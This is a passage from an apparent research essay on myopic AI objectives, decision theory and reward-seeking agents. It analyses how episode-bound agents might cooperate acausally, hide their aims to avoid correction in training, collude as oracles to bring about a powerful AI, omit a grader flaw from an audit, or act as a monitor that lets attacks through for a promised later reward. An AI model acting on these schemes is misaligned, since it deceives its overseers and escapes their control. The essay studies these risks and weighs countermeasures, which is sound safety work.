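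Elga noticed that his principle could lead to such a contest. Dr. Evil could have protected himself in advance by installing hundreds of brains in his own state of mind, each facing torture if it *did* surrender. His enemies could respond with thousands of brains, and he with millions. Elga calls this a "brain race" and admits it makes him uncomfortable.

Developers start such a race with an advantage, since they run many copies of their models anyway. If an outsider runs 1,000 copies that earn 1 for refraining, and the developers run 2,000 indistinguishable tests that earn 1 for pressing, an agent that knows this and divides its credence equally among these episodes will press. But the developers may not be able to match an adversary who will have far more computing power in the future.

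### What "episode 17" refers to inside a simulation

A fixed identifier might avoid the race altogether if "episode 17" refers only to the real episode 17. In that case, if the own-number agent is in a simulation, nothing it does changes R_17, and the simulator's reward has no value to it. Only the possibility that it is in the real episode affects its choice. An agent that is 99.9% sure it is in a simulation then expects 0.001 from pressing and 0 from refraining, so it presses. An indexical agent with the same beliefs would do what the simulator wanted.

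The developers' tests could still influence this agent if their results affected R_17, for example because the developers would cancel episode 17 after a failed test. A test that only offered its own reward would have no effect. So this reading prevents outsiders from influencing the agent by offering separate rewards, but it also makes some of the developers' incentives ineffective.

A simulation can also contain a launcher, a counter and a grader. The simulated agent also reads "maximize reward in episode 17", and its instruction may refer to the simulated episode. On one common view in the philosophy of language, a name refers to whatever its use traces back to. A person who had always lived in a simulation would then mean the simulated London when they said "London". Likewise, if a simulated launcher wrote the "17", it would refer to the seventeenth episode in the simulated log.

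If the agent might be in a simulation, it can't tell which reward its goal refers to. It wants a high reward in whichever episode its own launcher numbered 17, and "its own launcher" is an indexical, so what it refers to depends on who launched the agent. The agent will therefore weigh the simulator's reward just as an agent told to serve "this episode" would.

The answer may differ if the simulator copies a real agent halfway through the real episode 17. The copy's "17" traces back to the real launcher, so on this view it still refers to the real episode, much as someone moved to a replica of London in their sleep would still mean the real city by "London". A simulated reward wouldn't fulfil this copy's goal, though the copy might not realize that.

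The matter depends on which reward the agent has learned to value, so a designer can't settle it by choosing a theory of names. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) discusses a similar problem for an AI that predicts what its cameras will show. The AI might think of its cameras as a specific physical system, or as whatever produces data like the data it has seen, which could include simulated cameras. In the second case, a hostile future AI could run many simulations of the predictor and so change its predictions. The paper calls this "anthropic capture" and says the ideal solution would be a way to ensure that the predictor thinks of its cameras as a specific physical system.

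Ordinary training data can't distinguish the two conceptions, because both fit everything the real cameras have recorded. Rewards can't either, because an agent that wants a high score in one particular log and an agent that wants a high score in any log that looks like it from the inside earn the same reward in every real training episode. Replacing "this" with "17" makes the first goal possible to state but doesn't ensure that the agent learns it.

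### Telling the agent where it is

Another approach is to tell the agent where it is and have it act accordingly even if it has doubts. Xu and Hubinger recommend Armstrong's work on oracles, which are AIs that only answer questions. Armstrong wanted to stop oracles from making deals with one another, but his method fails if an oracle doesn't know which oracle it is. He therefore proposed telling the oracle that it is the one in this box, at this time, answering this question, and that if it isn't, it should behave as if it were. Because of the second part, the instruction could work even on an oracle that is almost certain it is in a simulation.

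One commenter asked what makes "this box" special. A distant superintelligence could be producing the question, the training data and the instruction, and nothing in the oracle's input would distinguish the intended box from a simulated one. An address or a serial number wouldn't help, because the simulation could copy it.

Another reader suggested describing both kinds of world to the oracle and telling it to give the simulated kind a probability of zero. The first commenter replied that such a belief has to come from how developers design or train the oracle. A sentence in the prompt isn't enough, because simulators can include the same sentence and still reward whatever answer they want.

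Xu and Hubinger mention a remedy in which the agent plans as BoMAI does, using only the single most probable model of the world. This might keep unlikely simulations from affecting its plans. A commenter on their post objected that this won't help an agent that thinks it is *probably* in a simulation. It would make such an agent easier to influence, because an agent that gives simulation a probability of 60% will plan as if the simulation were certain, and even a tiny reward will decide what it does.

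The remedy can also fail when the agent thinks the probability that it is in a simulation is below 50%. Suppose the agent assigns 40% to a single model in which it is in a simulation, and 10% to each of six models of the real world that differ in their details. The simulation is the most probable single model, although the agent assigns a 60% probability to being in the real world.

Xu and Hubinger also imagine a "dumb decision theory", whose agents always think they know who they are. But a commenter on the post points out that an agent could be sure it knows who it is and also sure that it is in a simulation. To rule this out, the agent would need a more specific belief, roughly that humans created it and that no other intelligence arranged for those humans to exist, except in the ordinary way that parents and institutions do. The commenter doubts that developers can yet shape an AI's beliefs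 so precisely.

Training alone may not correct the problem. Another commenter thinks that current methods reward agents for ignoring distant simulators, but only weakly, because such simulators would mostly reward the same behaviour as the real grader. To teach an agent to ignore them, developers would need training situations in which the simulators and the grader would reward different behaviour. In a similar proposal from Mallen, developers would train copies of the AI in situations that look identical, using reward functions designed by different people, and deploy only the copy trained on the developers' own reward function. That copy would have learned to follow its developers' incentives even when, as far as it could tell, somebody else might have been giving the reward.

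## Cooperation between episodes through correlated decisions

An agent that knows which episode it is in may still refrain from pressing the button because agents in other episodes reason as it does, even if nobody sends it a message, pays it or threatens it. Douglas Hofstadter called cooperation on this basis superrationality. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) applies the idea to agents so far apart in the universe that they can never interact.

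Oesterheld adapts a game from Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter, and each must answer C or D without consulting the others. Answering C adds $2 to everyone else's payoff, and answering D adds $5 to one's own, whatever the others do. Everyone gets $38 if all answer C but only $5 if all answer D. The players also learn from the letter that they think alike about strange problems such as this one. Oesterheld concludes that they should answer C, because a player who answers C can expect more of the others to have done the same.

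In the button game, help passes only from earlier episodes to later ones. The agent in episode 17 can spare the agent in episode 18, but only the agent in episode 16 can spare the agent in episode 17. Oesterheld argues that superrational cooperation doesn't need reciprocity. An agent can have reason to help those who can't help it, because its choice may correlate with the choices of others who can help it, even if it can't help them in return.

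### The button game under CDT and EDT

Xu and Hubinger make the case for refraining informally in *Open Problems with Myopia*. Agents at neighbouring steps reason alike and know it, so an agent that refrains can be fairly confident that its predecessor refrained too, which leaves it 9 points better off than if both had pressed. (One sentence of the post says that such agents might "press the button", but the argument requires them to refrain. Xu and Hubinger had changed the set-up while writing, and readers caught similar slips elsewhere.)

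Xu and Hubinger don't work out the game for each decision theory, but the calculation is short. If an agent with an indexical goal follows CDT and knows it is in episode n, where n is greater than 1, it presses, as before.

If it follows EDT, it asks what its own choice indicates about its predecessor. Let p₁ be the chance that the predecessor pressed given that this agent presses, and p₀ the chance given that it refrains. It expects 1 − 10p₁ from pressing and −10p₀ from refraining, so it refrains when

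10 · (p₁ − p₀) > 1.

The agent refrains even if p₁ exceeds p₀ by only slightly more than 0.1. If its predecessor makes the same choice with probability m, then p₁ = m and p₀ = 1 − m, so the agent refrains when m exceeds 55%. When m is 90%, the agent expects −8 from pressing and −1 from refraining.

The EDT agent cares no more about its successor than the CDT agent does, as its choice in episode 20 shows. Pressing there hurts nobody, yet an EDT agent that expects a 90% match refrains, because pressing would be evidence that the agent in episode 19 also pressed and so hurt the agent in episode 20.

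Refraining stands for deception in Xu and Hubinger's example, though it may look harmless because it raises the total from −170 to 1 if all but the last agent do it. An agent may exist in its present form only because earlier versions hid their aims and so avoided a large correction in training. If it expects to choose as they did, it has a reason to hide its aims too. Deployment, which Xu and Hubinger consider improbable but extremely valuable, could be a similar incentive.

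Reward-seeking instances may collude even though their goals are separate. In his May 2026 essay for Redwood Research, Mallen expects that sufficiently capable AIs could find a way to cooperate if they all stood to gain.

### How known numbers can unravel cooperation

The agent in episode 1 has no predecessor, so R(1) is 1 if it presses and 0 if it refrains. It therefore presses under both EDT and CDT. If the agent in episode 2 knows this, its own choice gives it no evidence about episode 1. Then p₁ and p₀ are both 1, so their difference is 0 and the agent presses to get −9 instead of −10. The agent in episode 3 can work this out and presses too. If every agent follows this argument and knows that the earlier ones did, cooperation fails in every episode through episode 20.

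An agent that was certain its predecessor had *refrained* would also press, since it would get 1 instead of 0. Once an agent is certain what its predecessor did, its own choice gives it no further evidence about that. Oesterheld observes that people usually have other evidence about how those around them will act, which makes the evidence from their own decisions less important. He therefore expects superrationality to matter little between agents on Earth. An AI system that can read the previous episode's log also has other evidence about what its predecessor did, so its own decision is less important as evidence.

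However, the unravelling requires a lot of confidence. Suppose an agent gives probability q to its predecessor having followed the argument and pressed regardless, and otherwise expects the predecessor to have chosen as it does. Then p₁ is 1 and p₀ is q, so the agent refrains whenever q is below 90%. The agent in episode 2 can easily be 90% sure that the agent in episode 1 pressed regardless. The agent in episode 15 depends on a chain of 14 earlier agents, and if it thinks each had an independent 99% chance of following the argument, it is only 87% sure that they all did, so it refrains. But if the agent in episode 16 can work out that the agent in episode 15 refrains, it presses.

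Serial numbers therefore make cooperation among EDT agents easier to unravel, however their goal is worded. Random run IDs make unraveling harder, because no agent can tell that it is the first. If an agent considers each of the 20 positions equally likely, and the correlation is the same at every position that has a predecessor, it refrains when (19/20) · 10 · (p₁ − p₀) exceeds 1. This raises the required p₁ − p₀ only from 0.1 to about 0.105.

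### Choosing a policy before reading the number

A UDT agent judges whole policies using the beliefs it held before reading any episode number. If it has an indexical goal and is equally likely to be in each episode, its expected reward is the average of all 20 rewards. Pressing in every episode gives an average of −8.5, and never pressing gives 0. The best policy is to press only in episode 20, which gives 0.05.

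The agent in episode 1 follows this policy even though it has no predecessor and loses a point by refraining, so cooperation doesn't unravel. But the word "this" in its goal no longer confines the agent to one episode. An updateless agent with an indexical goal acts just like an agent that cares about every episode equally, so it would also give up reward in one episode for any larger gain in another.

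### Whether different numbers make agents dissimilar

Agents with own-number goals have slightly different objectives, so it isn't obvious that they still count as similar reasoners.

Whether EDT agents cooperate depends on how strongly their choices correlate in practice. The players in Oesterheld's game care about different bank accounts, and Oesterheld argues that agents with different values can still correlate in whether they cooperate. Two copies of a model whose instructions differ by one numeral are more alike than those players. If the copies would otherwise always make the same choice, the different numeral would have to lower their match rate to 55% before the agent pressed. That seems unlikely, unless the numerals also lead the agents to reason through the unravelling argument.

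Whether updateless agents cooperate depends on how they treat the episode number in their goal. Suppose the agent in episode 17 takes R_17 as given and looks for the best policy for everyone to follow. R_17 would be −9 if everyone pressed, 0 if everyone refrained, and 1 if the agent in episode 16 refrained and the agent in episode 17 pressed. The agent in episode 17 therefore chooses a policy that makes an exception for itself. The agent in episode 16 does the same with R_16, so each agent presses in its own episode and R_17 ends at −9.

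The symmetry returns only if each agent treats the others' numbers as it treats its own. It would then consider only rules that apply to every number, such as "an agent told to maximize its own episode's reward refrains". Under such a rule, refraining raises R_17 by 9 points compared with pressing, and does the same for the reward of every other episode except the first.

An agent would reason this way if it treated the numeral in its instruction as one more observation. Before reading the numeral, it would have an equal chance of receiving each of the 20 goals, and if it averaged over them, it would choose as an updateless agent with an indexical goal does. If training or design has made the numeral part of the goal from the start, the agent has no such reason to average over the 20 goals. Replacing "this" with a numeral can therefore change what an updateless agent does, even if the agent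 knows its episode in both cases.

The shared-number goal avoids the dilemma because all the agents have the same goal. The table assumes that the agents know their episodes and each other's goals.

| Goal | CDT | EDT | Updateless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indexical | Press in every episode | Press in episode 1, then refrain wherever the correlation is strong enough | Refrain in 1 to 19, press in 20 |
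| Own-number | Press in every episode | As for the indexical goal | Press in every episode if the number is part of the goal, as for the indexical goal if it is an observation |
| Shared-number (17) | Refrain in 16, press in 17, no preference elsewhere | The same, if sure that the agent in 16 refrains | The same |

### Deferring in order to exist

In another game from Xu and Hubinger, the agent has two buttons. STOP ends the environment and gives the agent 1. DEFERENCE takes 1 from the agent and gives 10 to the agent of the previous episode.

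An agent that takes its existence for granted might press STOP. But its past self may be simulating it to decide whether to let it exist, in which case pressing DEFERENCE improves its chances of existing. Decision theorists call this kind of problem a counterfactual mugging, because the agent gives something up for a benefit that depends on what it would do in a situation that may not be real. The past self might not need a simulation, since it could reason about what its successor would do. Xu and Hubinger worry that a deployed AI could defer to the values of its past versions for the same reason, especially if it gives up almost nothing by deferring a little.

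This works only if existing is worth something to the agent. If an episode that never runs counts as a reward of 0, an agent that exists and defers does worse, getting −1. Deferring can still be the better choice if the agent's own successor also defers. Suppose the game continues after DEFERENCE and the agent thinks its successor will defer with probability d. Its expected reward is −1 + 10d from deferring and 1 from stopping, so it defers if d is above 20%. This is true even of a CDT agent, because pressing STOP would prevent the successor from ever rewarding it.

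If everyone knows which episode is the last, cooperation can also unravel from that episode backward. The last agent has no successor to reward it, so it stops cooperating. The agent before it expects this and stops as well, and so on back to the first.

For an agent that is already running, "this episode" certainly exists, but "episode 17" might never take place. An objective that uses the fixed identifier should therefore define R_17 for that case. If the value is −5, an updateless agent would rather exist and get −1, so it has a reason to defer. If the value is higher than the reward the agent expects from running, any agent with that goal has a reason to prevent episode 17 if it can.

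### A deliberately limited decision theory

Xu and Hubinger suspect that most of these problems arise because the agent is "too smart". Their remedy, the "dumb decision theory" (DDT) mentioned earlier, would place five requirements on its agents:

- They always defect against copies of themselves, and take both boxes when a predictor has filled them according to a forecast of their choice.
- They try to cheat on any deal with an agent they can't communicate with, and they can't bind themselves in advance.
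- They never reason about which episode or copy they might be.
- They never pay in a counterfactual mugging.
- They never turn themselves into agents with a different decision theory, or create such agents.

According to Xu and Hubinger, CDT meets the first, second and fourth requirements and may meet the third. It fails the last because CDT agents do worse than UDT or FDT agents in many problems that involve copies or predictors. A CDT agent that expects such a problem can gain by rewriting itself to cooperate.

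This failure matters less for an agent whose goal ends with its episode. If the agent rewrites itself in episode 17 of the button game, it can't change what the agent in episode 16 already did, so the rewrite would help only if somebody examined the rewritten agent and responded in a way that raised R_17. An agent with a longer-term goal has many more chances to benefit from rewriting itself.

One commenter was alarmed at depending on keeping AIs dumb in some important ways while they become more capable in others, and thought that ensuring an AI follows DDT would be about as hard as aligning it. A defender of DDT suggested in reply that DDT agents needn't be dumb in any deep sense. To a DDT agent, agents that make acausal deals would seem to be giving up utility for nothing. The defender conceded that it was awkward that UDT agents would get more utility in the problems such agents actually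 face.

### An agent that thinks it can't influence anyone

A 2021 post, *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, proposes a more definite theory called lonely CDT (LCDT). An LCDT agent starts with an ordinary causal model of the world. Before comparing its options, it finds every path from its own decision to another agent's decision and cuts the last link. It does the same for its own later decisions. It replaces the cut links with a fixed prior belief about what it will do, so it treats all those decisions as independent of its present choice.

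In one of the post's test problems, an agent must imitate a human over several rounds. If it gets every early round wrong, the human in the last round copies it, and this final match is worth so much that CDT and EDT agents fail on purpose until then. An LCDT agent doesn't think it can affect the last human, so it does its best in every round. It also sees no benefit in rewriting itself, because it thinks its later decisions don't depend on what it does now. This is relevant to the requirement that CDT doesn't meet, although the LCDT agent also has no reason to avoid rewriting itself.

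Indexical and own-number agents already press the button under CDT, so LCDT changes nothing for them in the button game. It matters more for a shared-number agent. In an earlier example, such an agent left a grader flaw out of its audit in episode 12 so that the developers wouldn't repair it before episode 17. An LCDT agent thinks its report can't affect what the developers decide, so it has no reason to leave the flaw out. It also has no reason to write instructions for its successor. But it still doesn't press the button in episode 16, because pressing would lower R_17 directly rather than through anyone's decision. The post acknowledges a similar loophole, in which an agent starts building a paperclip factory because it already expects its later self to continue the work.

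LCDT makes an agent much less useful. The agent has no reason to ask someone to open a door, since it assumes the request won't change what the person does. A commenter noted that if a human provides the reward, the agent is indifferent between all its actions. An instruction to maximize the grader's score would fail in the same way if the agent regarded the grader as an agent.

LCDT also depends on the agent's model labelling other agents correctly. If the model represents a person as a mechanism with no agent in it, nothing stops the LCDT agent from deceiving that person. Another commenter pointed out that an LCDT agent could predict which of two buttons someone will press and then swap the wires, which changes the result of the person's decision without influencing the decision. But the agent would see no point in hiding the swap, so people might catch it during training.

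The longest dispute in the comments concerns an LCDT agent that considers burning a kite while someone is flying it. The agent must assume that this won't change what the person does next, so it ends up almost certain that the kite is gone and fairly certain that the person is still flying it. A defender of LCDT accepted this result, because the agent uses the distorted beliefs only to choose an act and they don't interfere with what it learns. A critic answered that the agent might delete itself to free up disk space, since it assumes that its future self will produce the same output regardless. The defender accepted this too, because LCDT aims only to prevent deception. The post mainly recommends the theory for AIs that simulate other reasoners, whose job doesn't include influencing people.

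### Myopia as refusing improvements

Demski suggests thinking of myopia as a refusal to take certain Pareto improvements, which are changes that make at least one party better off and none worse off. Here, the parties are one agent's decisions at different times. If the agent took every such improvement, its behaviour would fit a single set of weights on rewards, whichever decision it was making. Demski therefore says that a myopic objective needs a decision theory that doesn't cooperate in prisoner's dilemmas. Otherwise, the separate decisions would cooperate and act like one long-term agent, as happens with the updateless agent in the button game.

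The button game also reveals a difficulty for this definition, because whether pressing counts as myopic depends on when one compares the outcomes. If all 20 agents press, the total reward is −170, yet no alternative is a Pareto improvement. Episode 1 loses a point unless its agent presses. Given that, episode 2 gets −10 instead of −9 unless its agent presses too, and the same holds for each later episode. Agents that know their numbers are therefore not refusing a Pareto improvement when they press. Before they learn their numbers, though, every agent would prefer an expected reward of 0.05 to the −8.5 expected if all press.

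Demski isn't satisfied with the definition either, because it describes what a myopic agent fails to do but not what it is trying to do. He also notes that weights on rewards don't capture every kind of inconsistency. A CDT agent faced with a predictor and two boxes takes both, but it would bind itself in advance to take only one. The same could happen with a shared-number goal. If the predictor examines the model in episode 16 and offers the boxes in episode 17, the agent in episode 16 wants the agent in episode 17 to take only one, but that agent takes both, even though the two weight rewards the same way.

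In the comments, Hubinger argued that even an agent that aims only at its next reward could be deceptive. He wanted an objective that depends on the agent's output but not on that output's consequences. Neither "maximize reward in this episode" nor "maximize reward in episode 17" satisfies this, since a reward is a consequence. Demski replied that one can turn any goal about the world into a goal about outputs by scoring each output according to its expected effects. Hubinger agreed and said he meant a function of the output that isn't computed from its consequences.

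### What training favours

Developers may not need a new decision theory if training already discourages cooperation. A commenter on Xu and Hubinger's post argues that policy-gradient training pushes reward-seeking agents to defect in prisoner's dilemmas and to refuse counterfactual muggings. The commenter expects such agents not to collude if developers train them in similar enough settings with several agents.

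A 2026 research note, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, explains how this can happen. A language model plays against a copy of itself. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator gets −1. An attempt's score is its average result against the others in its group, and training compares that score with the group's average, as in GRPO.

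Suppose that 12 of 16 attempts cooperate. Each cooperator meets 11 other cooperators and 4 defectors and averages about 0.47. Each defector meets 12 cooperators and 3 other defectors and averages 1.6. Defectors are above the group's average of 0.75 and cooperators are below it, so training makes defection more likely, even though a group of only cooperators would average 1 and a group of only defectors would average 0. Training favors defection in any mixed group. Training of this kind also made the language model Kimi K2.6 more likely to endorse CDT in the abstract, though according to the note, the effect may be much weaker in realistic training.

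The commenter on Xu and Hubinger's post makes an exception for training that selects whole policies instead of reinforcing single actions, such as population-based training, where some collusion could appear. In the button game, a developer who compares complete runs of 20 episodes would keep a policy that totals 1 over one that totals −170. This would select for the concern for other episodes that the objective was meant to exclude. The commenter also doubts that training can guarantee the last DDT requirement, because long-term values may prevail once an agent reasons at length.

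Other training methods can favour cooperation. According to *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), early attempts to train small neural networks together in social dilemmas produced greedy strategies. Researchers then developed opponent shaping, in which an agent accounts for how its behaviour affects what the others learn. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the first such algorithm, LOLA, could find tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move.

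*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) studies theoretical agents that include themselves in their model of the world. When two of them play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they can defect for many rounds and then, once they pass a threshold, cooperate in every round after that. A short test would show only the defection. A developer who wants agents to press the button in every episode would therefore need to test them over long runs. The developer would also need to reinforce each episode on its own reward and avoid choosing between models by their total reward over many episodes.

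## Trades, bribes and rewards paid after the episode

Agents that reason differently can't count on making the same choice, but they may still help each other if each can give the other something it wants. For agents with one-episode goals, that is reward for their own episode. An agent that wants only a high R_17 can gain by raising R_18 if someone raises R_17 in return, even if neither cares about the other's episode.

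### Two oracles that can reward each other

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong described such an exchange between counterfactual oracles, an especially cautious design proposed in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017). The design addresses the risk that an oracle rewarded for accurate predictions may prefer predictions that come true because people read them. After each answer, a random event with a small probability hides the answer from everyone. The oracle earns a reward only if the answer is hidden, based on how well it matches what then happens, so it gains nothing by influencing readers.

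The design makes the oracle less useful. According to *Contest*, a post offering $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, people can't ask it just anything or discuss a question with it, and its answer may describe a world they don't live in. The design also needs a myopic oracle. The discussion *problems with counterfactual oracles* says the oracle must care only about its reward on the current question, which may be hard to ensure.

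Two perfectly myopic oracles can still trade with each other. Suppose they answer different questions, separate random events decide whether people see each answer, and each oracle cares only about the cases where nobody sees its own. When nobody sees oracle 1's answer, people usually do see oracle 2's, so oracle 2 can influence the world in the cases that matter to oracle 1, and vice versa. Each could give an answer that leads people to build a powerful AI, which would then reward the other oracle. Each oracle would be rewarded in cases it cares about in return for helping the other in cases it doesn't.

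For example, suppose each answer has a 1% chance of staying hidden. An honest answer earns 0.6, because prediction is difficult, and an answer that serves the other oracle earns 0.5, because it predicts less well. But if oracle 2's answer has led people to build the powerful AI, that AI sets oracle 1's reward to 1 if oracle 1 did its part and 0 if it didn't. The table shows oracle 1's expected reward when its own answer stays hidden.

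| | Oracle 2 is honest | Oracle 2 serves oracle 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle 1 is honest | 0.6 | 0.006 |
| Oracle 1 serves oracle 2 | 0.5 | 0.995 |

Both oracles do better by serving each other than by being honest, and this leaves everyone else worse off. Numbering the questions doesn't help, because an oracle that wants a high reward on question 17 faces the same payoffs as one that wants a high reward on "this question".

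Armstrong says that two CDT oracles won't make this trade. In the example, if only one oracle departs from honesty, its reward falls from 0.6 to 0.5. But a CDT oracle that thinks there is more than about a 9% chance that the other will serve it does better by serving the other too.

Making only one oracle a CDT agent does not prevent the trade. Armstrong assumes that developers control their own oracle but not other people's, which may follow FDT. Suppose oracle 2 follows FDT and each oracle knows the other's program. Oracle 2 commits to serving oracle 1. Oracle 1 predicts this, treats it as fixed and compares 0.995 with 0.006, so it serves oracle 2. Oracle 2 doesn't have to commit beforehand if oracle 1 can predict that it will serve regardless. Armstrong compares this to extortion because the CDT oracle can't commit to resisting, but he considers it closer to a trade because both oracles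 gain. Switching oracle 1 to FDT wouldn't help, because both oracles would then be willing to trade.

### A decision theory that refuses every offer

Armstrong's remedy is a mixture of FDT and CDT that he calls anti-FDT, or AFDT. The designer first picks a harmless default answer. The oracle then reasons in two steps:

1. It supposes, as an FDT agent would, that its decision rule outputs the default wherever it runs, and works out what everyone else would do in response.
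2. It holds those responses fixed and chooses, as a CDT agent would, the answer with the best effects.

In the example, oracle 2 has no reason to serve an oracle that gives a default answer and offers nothing in return. Step 1 therefore predicts that oracle 2 will be honest, and in step 2 oracle 1 earns more by being honest (0.6) than by serving (0.5). Oracle 2 can work this out, so it has nothing to gain by proposing a deal.

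The choice of default affects the outcome. If the designer had picked the answer that serves oracle 2, the agent would have predicted in step 1 that oracle 2 serves in return, and would have chosen to serve in step 2. Armstrong notes that in most games where players gain by matching each other, an AFDT agent playing against itself ends up with its default.

The method also fails against an oracle that would serve oracle 1 whatever oracle 1 did. Step 1 then predicts that the other oracle will serve, and oracle 1's best response is to serve too. Other oracles therefore have an incentive to appear to have no choice. Armstrong wants the AFDT agent to notice when such behaviour isn't in the other oracle's interest, and to check whether some earlier agent built that oracle to behave this way. FDT agents also have to watch for extortion, but they must distinguish it from honest trade. An AFDT agent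 doesn't need to make that distinction, because it can treat every offer as if nobody had made it.

Refusing all offers makes the agent worse at dealing with others. It responds to what they would do if it gave the default answer, but they respond to its actual answer, so it can be wrong about what they will do. It also defects against copies of itself. An AFDT agent would therefore try to design a successor that follows a different theory, and developers have to make sure that neither the agent nor further training removes AFDT.

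No decision theory makes oracles safe if they answer in turn, each sees the earlier answers, and each earns reward for what happens after people read its own. The first oracle can then begin a sequence that the later ones have reason to complete, provided that the result rewards all of them before their episodes end. Even CDT agents would do this, because it relies only on ordinary cause and effect. If such oracles answer simultaneously, Armstrong expects CDT and AFDT to be safe and FDT to be dangerous.

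One commenter saw a danger even in oracles that never think about trade. Each might predict a world that lacks its own answer but contains the other oracle's. The two predictions could then support each other, because each is accurate if the other is. Myopia doesn't prevent this, since neither oracle is trying to bring anything about. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* also holds that the safety of counterfactual oracles depends partly on how several of them interact. According to the paper, the safest kind of oracle is blind to all effects of its predictions, including acausal ones, but is unlikely to arise by default.

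A simpler fix is to use one random draw for both oracles, so that people see both answers or neither. Each oracle then earns a reward only when nobody has read either answer, and it gets 0.5 instead of 0.6 for serving the other. This removes the gains from trade under any decision theory, but the owners of all the oracles have to take part.

### The chain of predictors

An oracle can also trade with an AI that doesn't exist yet. Suppose people ask a counterfactual oracle a question every morning, and each day's oracle predicts something two days ahead. A dangerous AI will arise on 9 December whatever the oracles do. The oracle that answers on 8 December gets its reward on 10 December, when this AI could make the prediction come true. In return, the oracle would have to give an answer that would have led people to build such an AI on 8 December if they had read it. The oracle of 7 December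 gets its reward on 9 December, so the AI of 8 December could offer it the same trade, and so on for each earlier day.

The oracle and the AI need different decision theories. The oracle can follow causal decision theory, because it only has to predict who will control its reward. The AI has to reward the oracle in a world where nobody read the answer, for the sake of a world where somebody did. This is a counterfactual mugging, and Dai pointed out that the chain fails if the AI wouldn't give the reward.

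Armstrong proposes breaking the chain with a date that no oracle's prediction period may include. If that date is 5 December, the oracles of 3 and 4 December must predict something that people can check by the end of the 4th, and nobody may ask a question on the 5th. The chain can run back from 9 December to 6 December, but an AI that arises on the 6th can't reward an oracle that received its final reward on the 4th. All the oracles before the gap are safe unless a dangerous AI arises independently before then.

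The gap has to fall on a fixed date. If each oracle may instead look two days ahead from "now", the periods overlap every day and the chain never breaks.

Armstrong also suggests prediction periods of a few minutes, so that an AI would have almost no time to take over and deliver a reward. He also proposes combining steep discounting with a threat of shutdown. Suppose an oracle earns reward every day for a year, each day counts half as much as the day before, and shutting the oracle down cancels everything it has earned. If an AI takes control after ten days, the reward it can still offer is about 0.1% of the total. If the oracle would otherwise have kept its earlier reward, it should refuse to help the AI when doing so carries more than about a 0.1% risk of shutdown.

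A chain of this kind can only speed up the arrival of an AI that would have arisen anyway, whereas oracles that trade directly, like the two in the table, could bring about an AI that would otherwise never have existed.

Developers can also build a chain on purpose. Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* (2026) proposes one for getting long-range forecasts from an AI that cares only about results it will see soon. At each step, the AI predicts what it will predict at the next step. Its reward depends on how the next prediction turns out, except for the last prediction, which is scored against the actual outcome. If forecasters score best by reporting what they expect, and all of them do so, the first forecast is an honest estimate of the distant outcome.

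Expected tampering affects earlier forecasts in the chain in the same way. Suppose the first forecaster thinks a project has a 20% chance of succeeding, but also sees a 30% chance that somebody will falsify the final result to record a success. Its best forecast for a recorded success is then 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 100% = 44%. In his May 2026 essay for Redwood Research, Mallen warns that long-range incentives could make an AI easier for outsiders to manipulate, and advises developers not to rely mostly on them when motivating an AI.

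### Payment after the episode has ended

A later actor doesn't need a chain if it can change the reward of an episode that is already over. Mallen raised this possibility in a February 2026 post, *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* His May essay mentions that whoever ends up in power could reward AIs for having helped, either through simulation, as described earlier, or by crediting the original episode with a higher reward.

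Suppose the agent in episode 17 expects a reward of 0.9 for honest work. Helping an outsider would lower this to 0.89, because the developers might notice. Let v be the probability that the outsider later controls the reward record and raises every helper's reward to 1, and suppose that one agent's help makes no difference to v. The agent expects 0.9 if it refuses and

0.89 · (1 − v) + 1 · v = 0.89 + 0.11v

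if it helps. It therefore helps when v is above 1/11, or about 9%. If the outsider would also cut every refuser's reward to 0, refusing is worth only 0.9 · (1 − v), and the agent helps when v is above about 1%.

One of Mallen's remedies is "satiation", which means giving the AI nearly everything it wants for as long as it appears to cooperate. If the developers raise the reward for honest work to 1 and helping the outsider still lowers its reward by 0.01, a bribe can't make helping worthwhile, because the outsider has nothing to add. A threat still can, and the threshold stays at about 1%. Satiation therefore also has to make the AI think the developers are likely to stay in control, which Mallen includes in the aim. He also discusses giving the AI false beliefs about who will win, but expects this to damage its strategic advice and would mainly consider it for monitors. Developers could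 also check an AI's written reasoning for thoughts about outsiders' incentives and discard any work based on them. Training against such thoughts is riskier, because the AI may learn to keep them out of what it writes.

Mallen expects many agents that want reward for their own episode to ignore anything that happens years later, including any reward given then, because in training their success always depended on more immediate results. But editing old rewards could teach them to care about late rewards, which is the risk Carlsmith warned of. In his January 2026 essay for Redwood Research, Mallen speculates that an agent that does care about late rewards might behave like a schemer, working for whichever future AI it expected to take over and reward it, even though it had no ambition of its own.

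The prospect of a later reward could also make a monitor unreliable, even if the AI it watches never sends it a message. The monitor might let an attack through because it expects the attacker to win and reward it afterward. Mallen suggests that developers could delete the monitor's transcripts so that nobody could later train on them to reward that particular run. Developers would lose little, since they can correct a faulty monitor by running it again on the same material. He isn't sure how a monitor would weigh other ways of rewarding it that take more resources.

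### Reasons the payment might never come

Once the winner has power, it no longer needs its helpers. Decision theorists call this problem Parfit's hitchhiker, after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds a man stranded in the desert and will take him to town only if she predicts he will pay her on arrival. Once he is in town, paying gains him nothing, so he won't pay if he follows CDT. The driver foresees this and leaves him behind.

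Mallen discusses the problem for agents that care only about the reward credited to a single action, but agents that care only about a single episode face much the same problem. The agents that end up controlling the reward system want a high reward for themselves and don't care about the rewards of those who helped them. In theory, reinforcement learning favours agents that follow causal decision theory (CDT), and such agents wouldn't reward their helpers afterwards. Potential helpers should foresee this, like the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, and refuse to help.

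He replies that the winner would lose almost nothing by rewarding its helpers. Suppose that raising the rewards of 1,000 helpers is as bad for the winner as losing 0.001 of its own reward. It will raise them if it values each helper's reward at more than a millionth of its own. A slight regard for others would be enough, as would a habit of keeping bargains that require very little. A CDT agent with no regard for others still wouldn't reward the helpers, however small the loss. But the winner might also be a person, or an AI that follows FDT, and either could have other reasons to keep a promise.

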